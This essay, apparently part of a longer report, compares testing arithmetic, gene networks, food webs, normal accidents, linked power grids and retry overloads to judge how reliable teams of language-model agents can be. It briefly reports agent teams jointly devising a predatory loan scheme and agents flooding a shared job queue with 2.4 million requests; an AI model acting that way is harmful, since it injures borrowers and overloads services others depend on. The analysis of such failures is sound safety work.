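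Rare failures need far more tests. Suppose that a system fails with probability p on each task, independently. The chance of seeing no failure in n tests is (1 − p)ⁿ. Setting this to 5 per cent gives the highest failure rate that is still reasonably compatible with a perfect record, which is approximately

p = 3/n.

After 300 tests without a failure, the failure rate is probably below 1 per cent. To show it is below one in 10,000, a developer needs about 30,000 tests without a failure. At that rate, a service that handles a million tasks a day could fail 100 times a day.

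Testing modules separately takes less work than testing the whole system, but it covers less. If each of ten modules fails on at most one task in 10,000, at most one task in 1,000 involves a failed module, whether or not the failures coincide. This limit does not cover cases where every module does its job but the combined result is bad, as when agents with narrow tasks together produced a predatory loan scheme. It also assumes the modules receive the same kinds of input in use as in their tests.

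Tests of the whole system have a similar weakness, because the formula only works if test tasks resemble those in actual use. *Risk Analysis Techniques for Governed LLM-based Multi-Agent Systems* (Reid, O'Callaghan et al., 2025) recommends testing in stages for this reason. Developers start with simulations and gradually expose the system to situations where a failure would matter more. They also compare it with suitable alternatives and have people try to make it fail. Staged testing cannot rule out a rare failure, but it can reduce the harm from the first one, and each stage adds to the number of realistic tests. If the developer replaces the model, much of that evidence may no longer apply. Teams running Opus 4.5 behaved so differently from teams running Opus 4.1 that thousands of tests of the older teams would have been a poor guide to the newer ones.

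## How far the comparisons with biology and engineering hold

Cells, ecosystems and power grids have run for far longer than any team of language-model agents. If the same principles govern all of these systems, that record could replace some of the tests that AI developers cannot afford. Kauffman based his threshold on a model of genes, and May intended his criterion for ecosystems. Both are worth checking against real gene networks and ecosystems before developers rely on them.

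### Gene networks and the edge of chaos

Kauffman suspected that evolution had brought cells close to the border between order and chaos, where they would be steady enough to function and flexible enough to adapt. The usual test is to flip one part of a Boolean model of a gene circuit and count how many parts differ one step later from a run without the flip. The average count is the network's sensitivity, and a network is ordered if this is below one and chaotic if it is above one.

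*Logic and connectivity jointly determine criticality in biological gene regulatory networks* (Daniels, Kim and colleagues, 2018) reports the sensitivity of 66 published models of gene circuits with 5 to 321 parts. The values clustered around one, as Kauffman had expected. But random networks with the same number of connections and average share of "on" entries in their tables were much more chaotic, so his formula would have given the wrong answer for most of the circuits.

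One reason is that genes with many inputs tend to have lopsided tables, with mostly "on" or mostly "off" entries. Suppose one gene has a single input and each entry in its table is "on" with probability 0.5, while another has five inputs and a probability of 0.9. A gene's expected sensitivity is 2Kp(1 − p), where K is its number of inputs and p is the probability of "on". This gives 0.5 for the first gene and 0.9 for the second, an average of 0.7. Using only the averages, three inputs per gene and a p(1 − p) of 0.17, gives 1.02, which wrongly puts the pair above the stability border of 1.

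The other reason is that most real genes follow canalizing rules, in which one input can determine the output by itself. In the rule "on if A is on, or if B and C are both on", for example, B and C make no difference whenever A is on. *Canalization as a stabilizing principle of gene regulatory networks* (Kadelka, 2025) describes a stricter class of rules, in which the remaining inputs can also determine the output, in a fixed order of precedence. Networks with random rules from this class have an expected sensitivity of exactly one, however many inputs each part has, so they can have more connections without becoming more chaotic.

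In *Effective connectivity determines the critical dynamics of biochemical networks*, Manicka, Marques-Pita and Rocha (2021) count an input only to the extent that it affects the output. By this measure, biochemical models have far fewer connections than their diagrams show, and it predicts the behaviour of random networks better than the number of connections does. The same measure would make sense for agents, because an agent that receives ten messages but follows its manager's message whenever there is one has far fewer than ten effective inputs.

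Park, Costa and colleagues (2023), in *Models of Cell Processes are Far from the Edge of Chaos*, studied 72 models from the same public collection as Daniels and colleagues but reached a different conclusion. They objected to how the usual test treats parts that represent outside conditions, such as the presence of a hormone. Nothing inside the model acts on these parts, so once flipped, they never flip back. Only nine of the 72 models lack such parts, and the average model has about five.

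Suppose a network has four outside parts and six internal ones. A flipped outside part stays flipped and changes one internal part, so two parts differ at the next step. A flipped internal part changes 0.6 parts on average. The sensitivity of the whole network is then (4 × 2 + 6 × 0.6)/10 = 1.16. This suggests chaos, although disturbances that start inside the network die out. When Park and colleagues disturbed only the internal parts of a gut microbe model, its sensitivity fell from about 1 to 0.39.

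Park and colleagues also followed disturbances for thousands of steps instead of one. In a model of the cell cycle of a small plant, *Arabidopsis*, the sensitivity is above 1.2 and the gap between the disturbed and undisturbed copies never closes. But the model has only one attractor, a cycle, and the copies are at different points on it, so a biologist would say that both cells behave the same way. After allowing for these differences in timing and leaving out the external parts, Park and colleagues found only two models in which disturbances grew in the long run. In every model, flipping a random internal part changed the long-run pattern of activity at most about a fifth of the time.

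The one-step test can also overstate stability. In a model of how tumour cells spread, most disturbances disappear immediately, so the sensitivity is low, but the few that survive grow and move the cell to a very different attractor.

For single circuits, the evidence for order is stronger, because Park and colleagues measured long-run behaviour directly, while Daniels and colleagues inferred it from one step. That evidence doesn't show whether whole cells are orderly, because each model covers only one process, such as cell division. Park and colleagues suggest that the border between order and chaos might appear only when orderly modules are connected. An outside part of one model is often an internal part of another, so the disturbances to outside parts that Park and colleagues set aside are the ones that modules would pass to each other.

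Both studies also depend on which models biologists have built and published. Kadelka warns that researchers may prefer to publish models with interesting properties, and that some have assumed canalizing rules to fill gaps in their data. Some of the order in the models may therefore come from these choices.

Kadelka also describes a weakness of canalizing rules. They keep most parts on or off most of the time, so a network's attractors tend to resemble one another. A small disturbance is unlikely to change which attractor the network reaches, but is relatively more likely to move it to a different one after it arrives. A team of agents might likewise recover from most mistakes made while working, yet easily change its answer after reaching one. A developer who disturbs the team only at the start of its work would not notice this.

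### When everything updates at once

Boolean models also show how much the outcome can depend on the timing of updates. Park and colleagues give the example of two genes that switch each other off. If the genes update one at a time, one of them ends up on and the other off. If they update together and both start off, both switch on, then both switch off, and the cycle never ends. In a model of cell death, the cell is twice as likely to die when its parts update one at a time.

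Timing may also change how many attractors a network has. Samuelsson and Troein proved that the number grows faster than any power of the network's size when all parts update together. In *Parity and time-reversal elucidate both decision-making in empirical models and attractor scaling*, Rozum, Gómez Tejeda Zañudo and colleagues (2020) instead updated one random part at a time, in networks of up to 16,384 parts at the border between order and chaos. The number of attractors grew roughly as the 0.12th power of the size, so a network a hundred times larger would have about 1.7 times as many. A notice on this version of the paper warns of errors, including incomplete proofs. If the result holds, many of the attractors that make random networks hard to forecast exist only because all parts update at exactly the same time.

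A developer can choose whether agents take turns or act at the same time. In the experiment by Ezaki, Imura and Nishinari, the 16 agents that all switched servers together behaved much like the two genes that update at once. Changing the schedule is often easier than changing the connections, so it makes sense to test different schedules first.

### Does complexity make real ecosystems less stable?

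Ecologists raised an objection to May. As Mazzarisi and Smerlak describe it, rainforests have many strongly interacting species and tend to be steady over time, while arctic communities have few species and often fluctuate widely. The comparison is suggestive, but the two also differ in climate, and populations can fluctuate with the weather. May's criterion, by contrast, is about whether a community returns to its fixed point after a small disturbance.

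In *No complexity–stability relationship in empirical ecosystems*, Jacquet, Moritz and colleagues (2016) tested the criterion on 116 food webs from seas, lakes and land. They started with published models that record how much each group of species eats, produces and loses to predators. From these figures they calculated how strongly each group affects every other, and then how much self-damping each food web would need to be stable. The number of species, the density of connections and the variation in coupling strength were all unrelated to stability.

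To find out why, Jacquet and colleagues shuffled the couplings in ways that removed one or more features of real food webs. Real webs have many weak couplings and a few strong ones. When they replaced this pattern with a bell curve with the same standard deviation, May's relationship appeared, and complexity explained 64 per cent of the differences in stability. Complexity explained 20 per cent when they removed the correlation between a predator's effect on its prey and the prey's effect on the predator.

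Weak couplings probably help stability because a loop amplifies disturbances strongly only if most of its couplings are strong. If one coupling in ten is strong and the strong ones are placed at random, only one three-coupling loop in a thousand consists entirely of strong couplings. *Interaction strengths in balanced carbon cycles* notes that observers have repeatedly found most interactions in natural communities to be very weak.

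These are calculations from field data, not experiments in which someone disturbed an ecosystem and watched it recover. The food webs had only 6 to 54 groups, and the data did not include how strongly each group limits its own growth. Other field studies disagree with one another. *Mediating role of food web structure in linking diversity to multidimensional stability* cites both positive and negative correlations between the number of groups and stability, and *Evolution of foraging behaviour induces variable complexity-stability relationships in mutualist-exploiter-predator communities* adds cases with no correlation.

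We might also expect no correlation even if May was right, because communities that exceed his limit would lose species until they fell below it. Ecologists would then mostly find communities within the limit, and it would instead show up as weaker or fewer couplings in larger communities. Jacquet and colleagues did find weaker couplings in food webs with more species and connections, although this wasn't enough to explain their main result.

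Microbes provide better evidence of a trade-off. *Complexity–stability trade-off in empirical microbial ecosystems* (Yonatan, Amit and colleagues, 2022) examines whether May's theory applies to natural microbial communities. A post about the research, *Human and sponge microbial communities exhibit a stability-complexity tradeoff*, reports that communities from different parts of the human body and from sea sponges in different places had less complex interactions when they contained more species. *Top-down analysis of the complexity of environmental and human-associated microbial ecosystems* (Yonatan, Amit and Bashan) estimates the density of interactions without first mapping which species affect which, and also finds lower density in larger communities.

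Gene networks in bacteria show a similar pattern, but it is weaker evidence. Campos-González and Freyre-González (2018), in *Evolutionary constraints on the complexity of genetic regulatory networks*, found that in 71 reconstructed networks, the density of connections fell about sixfold for every tenfold increase in the number of genes. They linked this to May's limit. But they had no measurements of coupling strength, so they inferred it by assuming the networks were at the limit. Random pieces of a single *E. coli* network also followed the trend. One reason is that the reconstructions leave out genes with no known connections, so a small network cannot have a very low density.

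Selection would hide the effect of size in AI systems too. Developers abandon teams of agents that don't work, so a survey of the large teams still in use might find them as reliable as small ones. Researchers have to vary team size deliberately and count the failures to measure its effect, as Anthropic did with groups of 10 to 80 agents building a game.

### How modules can evolve

Simon argued that systems made of stable parts are the ones that survive. Biologists have since looked for conditions that lead evolution to produce modules. They used computer simulations in which better solutions leave more copies of themselves, with small random changes.

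Nadav Kashtan and Uri Alon evolved logic circuits in 2005. The circuits solved a fixed problem without clear modules, but when the goal alternated between two problems built from the same sub-problems, they developed a module for each sub-problem. They could then switch between goals by changing a few connections between the modules. Changing the goal at random would not have the same effect, because the modules are useful only if the sub-problems recur.

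In 2013, Jeff Clune, Jean-Baptiste Mouret and Hod Lipson evolved modular neural networks without changing the goal during evolution. The small networks had to recognise patterns on the left and right of an artificial retina. Networks selected only for accuracy usually mixed the two sides. When selection also penalised connections, networks that handled the sides separately became much more common.

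Noise can also produce modules. In *Noisy dynamical systems evolve error correcting codes and modularity*, McCourt, Fiete and Chuang (2023) evolved Boolean networks that had to compute a simple function and hold the answer while noise gave each part about a 1 per cent chance of flipping at each step. In a network of eight parts, at least one flips in about 8 per cent of steps. Most of the evolved networks represented the two possible answers by states that differed in nearly every part. After a flip, the remaining parts returned the network to its previous state within a step or two.

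More than 80 per cent of the networks made fewer errors than a single noisy part would, and the median network made almost ten times fewer, although nobody had rewarded them directly for correcting errors. Error correction also protected them from mutations. Networks with error correction survived three successive mutations about as often as networks without it survived one. Modules appeared only when the task combined several simpler functions. Networks that computed one simple function had little visible structure.

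The correction works because the noise affects each part independently. Copies of one language model often make the same mistakes, so they would be much worse at correcting one another.

AI training includes some of these pressures. A large model trains on many tasks with common sub-problems, and sending data between processors takes time and energy. But the designers of a mixture-of-experts model set the number of experts before training, and the creators of an agent team usually assign its roles. In these simulations, modules evolved because modular networks did better at the task. Someone still has to check that the boundaries a designer chooses are in useful places.

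### Normal accidents and their critics

Engineering has a well-known theory of why connected systems fail, which Charles Perrow developed after the 1979 accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant. The faults in that accident were each minor but dangerous in combination. A relief valve stuck open, but a light in the control room went out because the valve had received the signal to close, so the operators believed it had closed. Other readings suggested that the reactor held too much water, so they reduced the emergency cooling, and part of the core melted.

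In *Normal Accidents* (1984), Perrow classified systems by two properties. A system is interactively complex if its parts can affect one another in ways that operators do not expect or cannot see. It is tightly coupled if disturbances spread quickly and there is little slack, leaving no time to work out what is happening. A dam is tightly coupled but fairly simple. A university is complex but loosely coupled, because there is usually time to deal with a problem in one department before it affects the others. A nuclear plant is both complex and tightly coupled, and Perrow argued that serious accidents in such systems are unavoidable, however well people run them.

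He also thought that these systems need two conflicting kinds of organisation. Their complexity requires people on the spot who can improvise, while their tight coupling requires everyone to follow a central plan without delay.

A system can be tightly coupled in Perrow's sense even if its coupling density is low. For example, a chain of ten agents has few connections, but it is tightly coupled if there is no time for checks between stages. Adding a day's delay for human review would loosen the coupling without removing any connections.

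Researchers at the University of California, Berkeley, including Todd La Porte, Karlene Roberts and Gene Rochlin, doubted that such accidents were unavoidable. They studied aircraft carriers, air traffic control and electricity companies that had few serious accidents despite dangerous work. On a carrier, even a junior sailor can stop a landing if something looks wrong, and in busy periods authority moves to whoever knows most about the problem. The same organisation can therefore rely on central planning at some times and improvisation at others.

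The engineer Nancy Leveson criticised both sides. With several colleagues, she argued in 2009 that some of the organisations in the Berkeley studies are not tightly coupled. Air traffic control, for example, keeps aircraft far apart so that a delay to one doesn't endanger the next. She also thought Perrow was too pessimistic, because designers can often reduce complexity and coupling instead of accepting them.

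Leveson mainly argues that reliable parts do not make a safe system. Her standard example is the Mars Polar Lander, which NASA lost in 1999. The most probable explanation is that the landing legs produced a brief signal as they unfolded, which was normal. The software treated this signal as contact with the ground, as its instructions allowed, and switched off the engines while the craft was still in the air. In her view, safety means keeping the behaviour of the whole system within limits, so engineers should look for limits that nobody is enforcing. The team of agents that planned predatory loans failed in a similar way, because no agent was responsible for the ethics of the complete plan.

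Perrow's theory is hard to test because he placed systems on his chart by judgement, and it is easy to call a system complex after it has had an accident. The theory can still be useful as a list of things to look for, such as hidden interactions and missing slack. The results with three agents on one server support the Berkeley group more than Perrow, because the outcome depended strongly on the model.

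### Linked power grids

Perrow's theory does not specify how many connections are too many. *Suppressing cascades of load in interdependent networks* (Brummitt, D'Souza and Leicht, 2011) answered that question for a simple model of two linked power grids. Load arrives one unit at a time at random parts of the grids, and a part with k connections fails when its load reaches k units. It then sends one unit to each neighbour, which may make them fail too. A few units disappear on the way, which prevents the whole system from filling up.

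After the model has run for a long time, a part with k connections is equally likely to hold any load from 0 to k − 1. One more unit therefore makes it fail with probability 1/k. If it fails, it sends out k units, so each unit that arrives causes on average k × 1/k = 1 further unit to move. This puts the system exactly at the border between cascades that die out quickly and cascades that grow without limit, where most cascades are small but a few are very large.

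Suppose every part has three connections within its own grid, and a share p of the parts also has one connection to the other grid. One failure then causes, on average, 1 − p/4 failures in its own grid and p/4 in the other, or 0.981 and 0.019 when p = 0.075. The links move some of the load to the other grid, where it usually causes no failure.

In simulations of two linked grids with 2,000 parts each, p was the probability that a part had a link to the other grid. Raising p from 0.001 to 0.075, or roughly 150 linked parts in each grid, reduced by about 70 per cent the chance that more than half of a grid would fail. Adding more links raised the chance again, because large cascades crossed over from the neighbouring grid more often and load that had left could come back. Each link also added capacity in this model, so more load built up before a cascade started.

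The two numbers of failures add up to one for every value of p, so the spectral radius is always one. A stability test based on the spectral radius would give the same result for the safest number of links and the most dangerous.

The best number of links also depends on what one wants to avoid. Small cascades became more common with every added link, and so did the largest cascades across both grids together, mainly because of the added capacity. When parts had three internal connections in one grid and four in the other, the first grid did best with p at about 0.05 and the second at about 0.3, so no single number of links was best for both owners.

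Brummitt and colleagues also ran the model on maps of two real grids in the southeastern United States, using the eight links that exist between them, then no links, then sixteen. Adding links shrank the largest cascades in one grid. But load still moved by the model's rules. Real electricity follows physical laws and can overload a line far from the original fault, so the figure of 0.075 is not a recommendation for real grids.

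Sharing load, as linked grids do, could also help AI systems that share work. An overloaded group of servers can pass jobs to another group with spare capacity, though too many such links could let one overload bring down both. Errors spread differently from load, because an agent that passes on a false claim usually retains it. A second team of agents can therefore relieve the first of a mistake only by checking the claim and sending back a correction.

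### Overloads that outlast their cause

In large computer services, a brief fault sometimes causes an overload that continues after engineers have fixed the fault. In 2021, Nathan Bronson and colleagues named this kind of failure "metastable". It happens most often because programs resend requests that have received no answer.

Suppose a database can handle 300 requests a second and receives 200. It stops for half a minute, and a queue builds up. Each program waits one second for an answer, then gives up and tries once more. When the database restarts, it reaches each request only after the program that sent it has given up, so every request fails. The database now receives 400 requests a second, 200 new and 200 repeated. This is more than it can handle, so the queue keeps growing even though the database is working again.

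In general, if N new requests arrive each second, programs repeat each failed request r times, and the capacity is C, the overload sustains itself when

(1 + r)N > C.

With these numbers, the system recovers by itself only if fewer than 150 new requests arrive each second. Between 150 and 300 it has two attractors, normal operation and complete failure. Ordinary monitoring shows nothing unusual before the fault, because the service is running at two thirds of its capacity. The service would also pass a small-disturbance test for stability, since a queue of a few requests clears quickly.

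Engineers can remove the second attractor by limiting repeated requests to, say, 10 per cent of new ones. The load then never exceeds 1.1N, which is below 300 when N is below about 273. They can also drop old requests from the queue or turn away new ones until the queue clears. All of this applies directly to agents that call a shared service. The agents that sent 2.4 million requests to Anthropic's job queue were repeating requests on a much larger scale, although that queue had limited places from the start.

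The flash crash of 6 May 2010 involved a different loop. US share prices fell very fast, taking the Dow Jones index down almost 1,000 points, and recovered most of the loss within about half an hour. According to US market regulators, a program was selling 75,000 futures contracts for one investor. It was set to sell an amount equal to 9 per cent of the previous minute's trading, whatever the price. Fast trading programs bought many of the contracts and then traded them back and forth. This raised trading volume, so the first program sold faster.

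A simple equation shows how such a rule can run away. Let V(t) be the volume in one minute and B the volume that has nothing to do with the sale. If every contract sold leads to m further trades among the other programs,

V(t+1) = B + 0.09(1 + m)V(t).

With m = 5, the gain is 0.54, and the volume levels off at about 2.2 times B. With m above about 10.1, the gain is greater than one, and the volume grows until something else stops it. On the day, an automatic five-second pause in the futures market gave buyers time to return, and prices there began to recover.

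The loop explains only part of the crash. Several market participants and researchers disputed how much the large sale mattered, and prosecutors later blamed a British trader who placed large orders he intended to cancel. But a rule that ties a program's activity to the activity around it is risky whatever caused this crash. An agent told to reply more often when a discussion is busy would be following such a rule.

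### Which assumptions carry over

Most of these theories assume that the connections stay fixed and that the signals are simple enough to count or measure. Many also assume that parts return to normal by themselves, and that nothing except the known connections makes the parts act alike. Confidence in a real system usually also depends on a history of selection or testing that has removed many of the arrangements that fail. The table gives a rough judgement of how far each assumption holds.

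| System | Fixed wiring | Simple signals | Self-damping | Independent parts | Selection or testing |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gene networks | Mostly | Roughly | Mostly | Partly | Long selection |
| Ecosystems | Partly | Mostly | Uncertain | No | Some selection |
| Power grids | Mostly | Yes | Partly | No | Long testing |
| Modular neural networks | Partly | No | In some designs | No | New for each model |
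| Language-model agents | No | No | Not by default | Rarely | Little |

The level of a gene's product falls unless the cell keeps making it, which provides damping, but a false statement in a shared document does not fade on its own. Even biology and engineering meet only some of the assumptions, since predators can switch prey and a hot day can overload many power lines at once. In a mixture of experts, the connections stay fixed after training, but the router changes which of them are active. Agents can also create new channels that nobody planned.

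Gene networks and ecosystems suggest quantities to measure in AI systems, but not limits to apply. Kauffman's threshold puts many of the gene circuits it was meant for on the wrong side, and May's three numbers do not predict which food webs are stable. A developer can still flip one agent's answer and count how many other agents' answers change, both immediately and at the end of the task. It would also be worth checking whether the agents have many weak influences on one another and a few strong ones, and whether the strong ones form loops.

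Work on accidents, power grids and the flash crash mainly suggests mechanisms to look for, such as a lack of slack, load that comes back, and rules that respond to activity they helped create. The simulations of evolution suggest conditions under which modules are likely to form. None of this work shows how many connections a team of agents can safely have.

The condition for repeated requests is the exception, because it does not depend on how a program works or what its messages mean. An operator can measure new requests, repeats and capacity, and the same inequality applies whether the requests come from ordinary software or from language models. The inequality becomes less exact if agents invent new ways to repeat a request, so the limit has to be in the receiving service, not in the agents' instructions.
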